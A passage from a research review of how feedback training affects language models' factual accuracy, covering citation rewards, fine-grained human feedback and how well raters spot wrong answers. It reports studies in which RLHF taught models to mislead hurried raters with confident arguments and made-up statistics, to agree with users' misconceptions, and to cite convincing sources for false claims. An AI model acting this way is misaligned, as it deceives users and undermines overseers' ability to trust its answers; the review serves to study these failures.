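Glaese and colleagues fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the original model, which had no search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies true, against 44% for the original model. About 80% of Sparrow's replies were at least "mostly true". Sparrow combined search, imitation, reinforcement learning and selection, so this comparison can't show how much the feedback contributed. These systems provide good evidence that feedback makes answers better supported, but little evidence that it makes them more accurate.

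### A false claim with a genuine quotation

One TruthfulQA question asks what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article that gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings". The quotation is genuine, and raters marked the answer both plausible and supported, but the answer is false.

Menick and colleagues had people judge the same TruthfulQA answers in two ways. Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible when they saw the quotations, but only 22.4% truthful when they saw the benchmark's reference answers instead. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore rated supported and plausible but were false, which is almost half of all the false answers.

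GopherCite was less truthful than Gopher without citations, which was truthful on 31.0% of the questions. GopherCite also answered more often, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative was about the same for both models (22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher). This version of GopherCite used imitation and picked the best of 16 answers, so the test doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

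Part of the problem is that hardly anyone publishes a page denying, for example, that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that has to quote a source can't easily support the true answer. But when asked how much of their brain people use, GopherCite found an article debunking the 10% myth and correctly answered "all of it".

WebGPT did much better on the same benchmark, with answers that were truthful 75% of the time and both truthful and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instruction to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite, by contrast, treated whatever Google returned as reliable. But the systems also had different base models and search methods, so the comparison only suggests that source quality matters. WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable pages.

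Nakano and colleagues also worried about a risk that better sources would not remove. The model chooses which references the rater sees, so training rewards it for finding convincing ones, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Suppose 2% of the pages on a topic support a false claim. A model that reads 64 randomly chosen pages has a 73% chance of finding at least one that supports the claim, and the rater sees only that page. A model that searches more thoroughly is therefore better able to support false claims as well as true ones.

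Nakano and colleagues saw possible early signs of this. They asked WebGPT 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, worded in a sceptical, neutral or affirming way. WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed the false belief was true, though the test was too small for firm conclusions. As a remedy, both the WebGPT and GopherCite teams suggested debate, in which another model looks for evidence against the claim.

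Citations can also make readers trust an answer more than they should. People found Sparrow trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the original model. Sparrow was more accurate, so some extra trust was justified. But a well-chosen quotation gives readers more reason to believe a claim even when it is false.

### Automatic rewards for citations

Paying people to check quotations is slow, so later researchers replaced them with programs. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained Llama-2 7B to answer questions from five retrieved passages. The model first imitated ChatGPT's answers with citations. It then received three rewards, each for a different part of the answer:

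- The correctness reward depended on how many of the important facts in a reference list the answer included.
- Each sentence earned a reward if the passages it cited implied it, according to a model that judges whether one text follows from another.
- Each citation earned a reward if it helped to support its sentence.

The team trained separate models without some of the rewards to see what each reward did. In this experiment, each model wrote candidate sentences, a search kept the sequences with the highest total reward, and the model learned to imitate those sequences. ASQA is a set of ambiguous factual questions.

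| Rewards used | ASQA: key facts included | Sentences supported | ELI5: key facts included | Sentences supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 11.9% | 61.3% |
| Correctness only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 41.1% |
| Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 11.2% | 62.9% |

Training with only the correctness reward produced answers that included slightly more of the key facts, but far fewer of their sentences had support. Training with only the citation rewards produced the best-supported answers, but they included the fewest key facts, so a model can evidently become much better at citing without becoming more correct.

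The same thing happened on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training. After selection and reinforcement learning with all three rewards, the share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, so readers could check a larger share of what the model wrote. Factual precision, the share of claims that were true, barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. Most claims had been true before training, but many lacked a citation that supported them. The answers also became about 14% shorter.

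Huang and colleagues also read 30 of the trained model's answers and sorted the citation errors by type. The percentages they report correspond to 19 errors: 12 misreadings of the cited passages, 6 irrelevant citations and 1 citation of the wrong passage. A reader can catch misreadings, the most common type, only by reading the source closely.

Commercial models made many citation errors too. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark in which models must cite individual sentences from long documents. Its recall score measures how fully the cited sentences support each statement, with some credit for partial support.

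| Model | Varied everyday requests | Questions about one document | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 79.0% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.0% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1% | 29.8% | 16.2% |

These models are several generations old, and GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. The models were also given the right documents, while a model that searches the open web has to find good pages as well as cite them correctly.

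Chuang and colleagues found a way to reward citations without human labels or a separate checking model. The model's own probabilities show how much it relied on the sentences it cited:

$$R=\ln p(r\mid E)-\ln p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

Here *r* is a statement, *C* is the whole document and *E* is the set of cited sentences. The first term is high if the model would still write the statement after reading only the cited sentences. The second term is low if the model would be unlikely to write the statement with those sentences removed from the document. A good citation is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the model to write the statement.

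The team started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could already cite sources. For each statement, the team sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. It then used SimPO, a method similar to DPO, to train the model to prefer answers with these citations to its original answers. The citation score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Selecting the best of ten citations again after training raised it to 79.1.

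The responses in each training pair differed only in their citations, so the method didn't directly train the model to make truer statements. LongBench-Cite scores the correctness of answers separately. The reward also can't detect the misreadings that Huang and colleagues found. If the model misreads a passage, that passage still makes the model more likely to generate the wrong statement, so citing it earns a high reward.

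### Rewarding support and correctness together

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, rewarded both support and correct answers, and tested the method on law and medicine. In the legal task, the model read a case from a bar exam together with a passage of law, explained its reasoning and chose one of four answers. In the medical task, it read a heart patient's hospital record and listed the most likely diagnoses. The reward was

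$$R=F+C+2G$$

where *F* is 1 if the answer is in the right format and *C* is 1 if a bar exam answer is correct. For diagnoses, *C* is the share that match the hospital's codes. *G* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the evidence supports the reasoning, again according to a model that judges whether one text follows from another. It is 0 if the evidence contradicts the reasoning and 0.5 if it neither supports nor contradicts it.

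The main legal result is that Llama-3.1-8B's "faithfulness" rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Tamo and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of correct answers whose reasoning has support. Accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it may not have improved at all. Most of the change came from better-supported reasoning, with about the same number of correct answers.

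The training also increased the number of wrong answers with support. Tamo and colleagues don't list these separately, so the last column below is 100% minus the categories they do list.

| | Correct | Correct and supported | Wrong but supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, bar exam: before | 57.3% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| After | 60.7% | 41.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, bar exam: before | 60.7% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
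| After | 60.7% | 37.6% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, diagnoses: before | 43.9% | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| After | 70.4% | 61.6% | 24.0% |

After training, Llama-3.1-8B gave three times as many wrong but supported answers to the bar exam. The share of its supported answers that were correct fell from 73% to 65%. The numbers are small, and this share rose for the other three models tested on the bar exam. Still, a lawyer using the trained Llama model would see good support much more often, including for many wrong answers.

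The weights in the reward help explain this. A wrong answer with full support scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A correct answer whose reasoning the evidence neither supports nor contradicts also scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the reward doesn't favor the correct answer. Raising the weight on correctness above 2 would make every correct answer score higher than every wrong one, though the model might then support its reasoning less well.

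On the medical task, both support and correctness rose. Tamo and colleagues measured accuracy there with F1, which combines the share of the model's top three diagnoses that were right with the share of the patient's actual diagnoses that it found. For Llama-3.2-3B, F1 rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Rewarding only correctness and format did slightly better, at 57.5, while training on preference pairs ranked only by support reached 38.7. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs came from several models, but the gain in accuracy clearly came mainly from the reward for correct diagnoses. When a second model judged the evidence in the medical task, support still improved for all five models, but by less.

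Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, used a source to improve accuracy without asking the model to cite anything. They rewarded each sentence according to how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In a hand check of 700 sentences, 24% were correct when the pair never appeared together, and 81% were correct when it appeared together at least 20 times. A second reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one. After training, six models answered more questions correctly on all five tests, without access to Wikipedia. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose from 32.4% to 37.7%.

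This measures correctness directly, but the comparison with the untrained models doesn't show how much of the gain came from Wikipedia and how much from the known answers. The Wikipedia reward is also crude because it ignores how the two named things are related. A sentence calling Sydney the capital of Australia would score well because the two names often appear together. The reward for the final answer is meant to correct such mistakes.

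Rewarding a model for supporting its answers is most likely to improve accuracy when the sources are reliable and the model can't search widely for a page that agrees with it. Answering from a supplied contract or a patient's record meets these conditions better than searching the open web. Even then, the bar exam results show that a model can support a wrong answer with accurate evidence. Rewarding right answers directly improves accuracy more when they are known, and the reward for support helps people check the result. If the right answers aren't known, the rater also needs to see the best evidence against an answer.

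## Human feedback that marks individual errors

One long answer is rarely better than another in every respect. One may contain a wrong date while the other omits half of what the user asked for, and a rater comparing them can only choose which is better overall. If raters instead mark the incorrect words, the reward model can learn from those marks directly rather than infer the raters' objections from many comparisons.

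### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested this on questions that came with Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers, then had raters mark three kinds of fault in its answers to about 2,850 more questions:

- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text
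- facts that the passages contradicted or didn't mention
- missing information that the passages contained

The same raters also ranked whole answers for comparison. Both tasks took about six minutes per question.

Each kind of fault had its own reward model. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 after each part of a sentence, the factual model did the same after each full sentence, and the completeness model gave one score at the end. The reward at word *t* was

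$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where *R*ₖ is the score for fault *k*, *w*ₖ is its weight, and *T*ⱼᵏ is the position where segment *j* ends. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weight on facts was 0.5, so each sentence gained or lost 0.5 where it ended, much as in the later automatic method RLFH.

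The reward models scored the finished models as follows:

| Model | Sentences with no factual error | Sentence parts with no irrelevance | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 answers | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| SFT on all 3,853 answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.04 |
| RLHF from rankings | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
| RLHF from marked errors | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

These scores favour the last model because it was trained against the same reward models. But when people marked errors in 200 answers from each model, they also found the fewest factual errors in its answers. Training on rankings of whole answers greatly reduced factual errors too, so raters who had the passages gave a useful signal whether they ranked answers or marked errors. People preferred the overall answer from the model trained on marked errors in 61 cases (30.5%) and from the ranking-trained model in 49 (24.5%),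 with ties for the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Narrower questions were easier to learn from. The completeness model agreed with held-out comparisons on 70.9% of pairs, while the model trained on overall rankings agreed on 57.2%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but about two-thirds of the training sentences had no factual error, so always answering "no error" would score nearly 70%. Raters seldom marked exactly the same words, but 92% of the time they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

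Wu and colleagues separated errors by type and, at the same time, began giving rewards within the answer. When they removed one reward at a time, the results showed that separating the types mattered. After training with only the relevance and completeness rewards, 64.0% of the model's sentences passed the factual check on development questions, down from 73.5% before reinforcement learning. With the factual reward included, 82.5% passed. Asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, the model trained without the factual reward answered about $2 billion, which is the passage's figure for the whole disaster.

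Without the relevance reward, answers grew by about three-quarters as the model copied long stretches of the passages. Just lowering the weight on relevance also made answers longer and raised the factual score to 86.0%. More than 80% of the factual errors raters marked were in direct answers to the question, not in background information, so a model can raise its factual score by adding copied background.

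A side experiment on toxic language comes closer to isolating the effect of where feedback is placed. The same program scored either the whole text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The average toxicity of the most toxic of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score per text, and to 0.081 with a score per sentence. The sentence-level run used a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, which tends to lower toxicity by itself, though the team chose the settings to keep fluency similar.

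More recent work on text has measured preference instead of accuracy. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people mark what they liked and disliked in 277 answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The model rewrote the disliked parts one at a time and was then trained to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons, which implies it would win about 73% of the time. Marking added only 9% to the raters' time, but their agreement on exact spans was negligible, partly because they hadn't been asked to mark everything they liked or disliked.

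### When the rater can see the picture

Models that answer questions about images are a good test of human feedback, because a rater can check most claims by looking at the image. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Raters had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and consider helpfulness only if neither answer had any, but they did not mark individual errors.

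The reward model that replaced the human raters during training started from the same image model that was hallucinating, and it sometimes missed errors about the pictures that a person would catch. The team therefore gave it extra facts, such as five human-written captions of each image. They also used known answers to some questions and penalised length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. The resulting model is called LLaVA-RLHF.

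They tested it on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6 with the help of human-written answers. Ordinary RLHF left the 7-billion-parameter model's score at 1.8, while the version with extra facts reached 2.1. But the share of answers with a hallucination did not fall:

| Model | 7B: score | 7B: hallucinated | 13B: score | 13B: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.55 | 76% | 1.11 | 84% |
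| After SFT | 1.76 | 67% | 2.43 | 55% |
| After RLHF with extra facts | 2.05 | 68% | 2.53 | 57% |

All of the reduction in hallucination rate came from supervised fine-tuning on better data. The grading scale also gives credit for informativeness, so the score can rise while the hallucination rate stays the same. On a separate test of general answer quality, feedback raised the 7B model's score from 86.3 to 94.1. Telling raters to put accuracy first was evidently not enough to make this model hallucinate less often, even with captions for the reward model.

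### Correcting the wrong words

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people rewrite the hallucinated parts of an answer and leave the rest alone. They collected only 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. They then paired each corrected answer with its original for DPO. The two differed almost only in how accurately they described the picture, so training had little opportunity to reward tone or style.

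Ordinary DPO gives every word equal weight, including the many that the rater left unchanged. Yu and colleagues gave corrected words more weight when calculating an answer's log-probability:

$$\ln\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in u}\ln p_i+\gamma\sum_{i\in c}\ln p_i\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|$$

Here *u* is the set of unchanged words, *c* the set of corrected ones, and *p*ᵢ the probability of word *i*. The team set γ to 5. If 10 of 64 words were corrected, they would make up 48% of the total weight instead of 16%.

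The starting model was Muffin, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model. People then marked hallucinations in 146 answers from each version. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucination of each kind.

| Version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on short visual questions | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
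| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| With corrections, weighted DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, covers only hallucinated objects. Hallucinations of any kind fell by 26% in relative terms. Half of that reduction came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of short visual questions with human answers. The other half came from the corrections, as did the whole improvement on objects.

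Ordinary DPO did only 2 points worse than the weighted version, a difference of about three answers out of 146. It did equally well on objects and better on numbers. The weighting may help, but the training data matter much more.

The team also replaced the corrections with 2,200 of the whole-answer comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF. Corrections reduced hallucination faster for a given amount of data, and 200 of them did about as well as all 2,200 comparisons. This is the most direct evidence from human raters that localised feedback is more efficient, but the test wasn't quite fair because the comparisons involved answers from a different model, while the corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes. A correction also contains the right answer and may take longer to produce, so 200 corrections don't necessarily take less work than 2,200 comparisons.

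RLHF-V may also have learned to give less detail. The share of detailed image descriptions that mentioned a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. Its score for detailed description also fell, from 79.7 to 75.3, although GPT-4 rated its answers on MMHal-Bench more informative than Muffin's. Nobody counted the correct claims, so it is unclear how much true detail was lost.

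When Yu and colleagues used the same corrections to train LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer a possible explanation. DPO rewards a relative increase in an answer's probability, so the training loss can become small while the model still almost never writes that answer. Suppose training raises a corrected answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. With β at 0.5 and the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the pair's influence on training falls from 50% of its maximum to about 3%, even though the model remains very unlikely to produce the correction.

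They address this problem by fine-tuning the model on the corrected answers before applying DPO. They report that this method, using 4,800 examples corrected by GPT-4V, led to lower hallucination rates than an earlier method that used 16,000. The problem resembles the FLAME result, in which training a model to prefer accurate but unfamiliar biographies increased errors, although an answer with a few changed words is much closer to the model's own writing than a whole new biography is.

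### Automatic judges and current models

Researchers have since replaced most of the human correctors with models. *RLAIF-V* (2024), for example, uses an open model to label the answers. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) lists hallucination rates averaged over two tests. The rate for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, was 49.8% before DPO and 50.1% after ordinary DPO, but the best DPO variant tested lowered it to 33.5%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL started at 24.3%, and ordinary DPO lowered its rate only to 23.7%. Large reductions on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore be weak evidence of how much feedback improves current models.

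*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) is the strongest recent test, because it uses a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3-VL series and compares localised with whole-answer rewards under otherwise equal conditions. The model wrote eight captions for each of 10,000 images. Gemini 3 Pro compared each caption with a reference caption, listed the differences and checked each one against the image. One version of the reward was

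$$R=1-\frac{E}{W_{\max}D}$$

where *D* is the number of differences, *E* is the total severity of the caption's errors and omissions on them, and *W*ₘₐₓ is the highest severity weight. A second version compared the caption's errors with those of the reference. The judge also penalised words such as "possibly" when the picture was clear, because hedging would otherwise be an easy way to avoid errors.

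In the comparison runs, the same judge gave each caption one score from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of the important facts. On a separate captioning test that measures both correctness and coverage, average scores fell from 69.5 after SFT to 67.9 with a reference caption and 65.8 without one. The localised reward raised the average to 71.5 when it compared errors with the reference, and left it almost unchanged at 69.3 when it did not.

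Localised scoring doesn't remove the trade-off between errors and detail, but it lets developers choose a point on it:

| Severity weights (mild, medium, severe) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Gemini also wrote the SFT captions and did the final counting, so its biases may have influenced the results. Three experts judged 87% of its labels correct. GPT-5.2's counts correlated moderately with Gemini's for hallucinations (a rank correlation of 0.54) and less for missing facts (0.33).

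Gemini did not always find the errors in a caption, even with access to the image. It found 0.97 hallucinations per caption without a human-written reference, compared with 1.52 for the same captions with one. The reference seems to help by drawing attention to details worth checking, even though the image determines whether those details are correct.

### Facts the rater cannot see

In all of these experiments, the evaluator had a picture or a source text. No team tested having people mark errors without such a reference, so the results can't show how much of the benefit would remain for a biography or a medical answer written from memory.

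Marking individual errors may improve accuracy much less when raters have no source to check against. They can then mark only what sounds wrong to them, so they may miss a fluent falsehood and mark a surprising truth. Asking them to mark the exact words doesn't give them the missing knowledge. It could even do harm, because RLHF-V's weighting would train the model most strongly against true words that a rater had mistakenly "corrected".

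Replacing an error with the right answer, once someone has looked it up, creates a different problem. An image model can learn from a correction to use what is in the picture. A model writing from memory has no such source to consult, so a corrected birth year could teach it to guess, as Schulman argued about imitation. Deleting the wrong year would be safer than replacing it. Sun and colleagues note that image models have a milder form of this problem, because people writing example answers don't know which details the model can make out.

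Marks on individual words also miss what an answer leaves out. Wu and colleagues needed raters to judge the whole answer separately to catch missing information, which the raters could do because they had the passages. The shopper in the *Machine Bullshit* experiment saw only prices and so could not have marked a missing drawback.

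## How well evaluators recognise correct answers

Feedback training can teach accuracy only if the evaluator approves of true answers more often than false ones. Researchers can test evaluators on this using answers the researchers already know to be right or wrong. People do badly on these tests when they are short of time or when a wrong answer sounds confident, though some kinds of help make them more accurate.

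### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious in some answers and assertive in others. Crowdworkers, who were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for seven kinds of error. The researchers checked about 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

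| Style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Researchers | Misstated the request: crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers marked the fewest there. Crowdworkers marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers and only 9% in assertive ones. The researchers' rates are based on roughly 50 to 60 answers per style, so estimates of the differences between styles are imprecise, but the gap between researchers and crowdworkers is too large to be due to chance.

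The crowdworkers probably looked up very little. They were paid 60 pence per pair of answers and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

A separate group rated the overall quality of answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated (0.68), so a model trained on such ratings could learn to sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

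### Judging long passages in three minutes

Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether feedback training itself makes answers harder to judge. They used two tasks:

- In question answering, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the choice was right.
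- In programming, the model solved problems from a benchmark called APPS. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs.

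| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate: before | After | Wrong answers accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

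Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the change. The trained model's answers contained more convincing made-up statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas the original model's sometimes contradicted themselves. Its programs were also harder to read. One wrong program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

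However, raters had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 English words. Reading a whole passage in that time would require about 1,250 words a minute, so raters could only search for the relevant part. They got about two in five judgments wrong even before RLHF.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code. Training gave the model only about the first 480 tokens of each story, and GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The trained model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so training could teach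 little except how to sound persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the general-reward experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. With the full story available to both the model and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but hid the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

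The last two runs differ mainly in access to the story, so they are good evidence that a reward learned from ordinary human preferences can improve accuracy when the facts are available. But the evaluator and the model in training both regained access to the story, so the runs don't separate the evaluator's contribution from the model's.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable, since real evaluators often lack the facts, as the shopper in the *Machine Bullshit* experiment did. But the original paper mentioned neither choice, and few developers would knowingly train a model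 on questions it can't answer.

The critique leaves part of the original result intact. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and used no human raters. They found cut-off text in about a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. Nobody has disputed that hurried raters accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment is best read as evidence of what RLHF does when neither the model nor the reward model has access to the facts.

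### Judges that prefer agreement

Evaluators may also favour sycophantic answers, meaning ones that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistant to be helpful. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

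In a test on 266 misconceptions, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

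Whether such a bias makes a model worse depends on the model too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far training shifts a model towards agreeing with a user's false belief. For light training, and with β as the weight of the KL penalty, their result is approximately

$$\text{change in agreement}\;\approx\;\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)}{\beta}$$

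Here *p* is how often the model agreed with the false belief before training, and the two averages are the reward model's mean scores for agreeing answers and for corrections. If corrections score higher on average, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model agrees half the time. For the same reward gap, such a model shifts about five times as far as one that agrees 5% of the time. Under heavier training, the averages can be misleading, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may have most of the effect.

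Shapira and colleagues compared how publicly available reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief and answers that correct it. For each question, they generated 64 answers of each kind. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most questions, but training with them would encourage sycophancy on a large minority.

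More recent work suggests that human preference data are less to blame than this implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The team, at Meta, compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human judgments:

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
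|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. The gap was about 14 points on valid factual claims in the first two collections. On false or unjustified moral and interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. The bias therefore depends on who judges and the instructions they receive, so developers can reduce it by collecting different data. Even appropriate agreement carries some risk, because a model may learn from it to agree in general.

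Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 reward model selected fewer sycophantic answers when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. Without that request, when choosing among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, it picked one that went along with the misconception about 75% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would have done so about 25% of the time.

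### Critiques written by models

A rater who misses an error may still recognise it when someone points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked labellers from OpenAI's pool to list every flaw they could find in the summaries. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight criticisms written by a model.

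To get a reliable measure, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when given critiques written by a model. The assisted raters weren't just accepting the model's suggestions, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% for raters working alone.

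Critiques also lowered the ratings that would go into training. On summaries written by a model, raters working alone found a flaw in 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found a flaw in 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

Even with help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The model's critiques were less useful than human ones, and the model seemed to detect flaws that it didn't describe. It was better at judging whether an answer was flawed than at critiquing it, and there was no clear sign that this gap closes in larger models. Training models to write better critiques might reduce it.

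McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless, although most of those tasks did not involve code.

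However, the critic sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject a correct answer. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A rater who can run the code can test whether a reported bug is real, but a rater judging a biography without a source has no equivalent check.

### Debate between models

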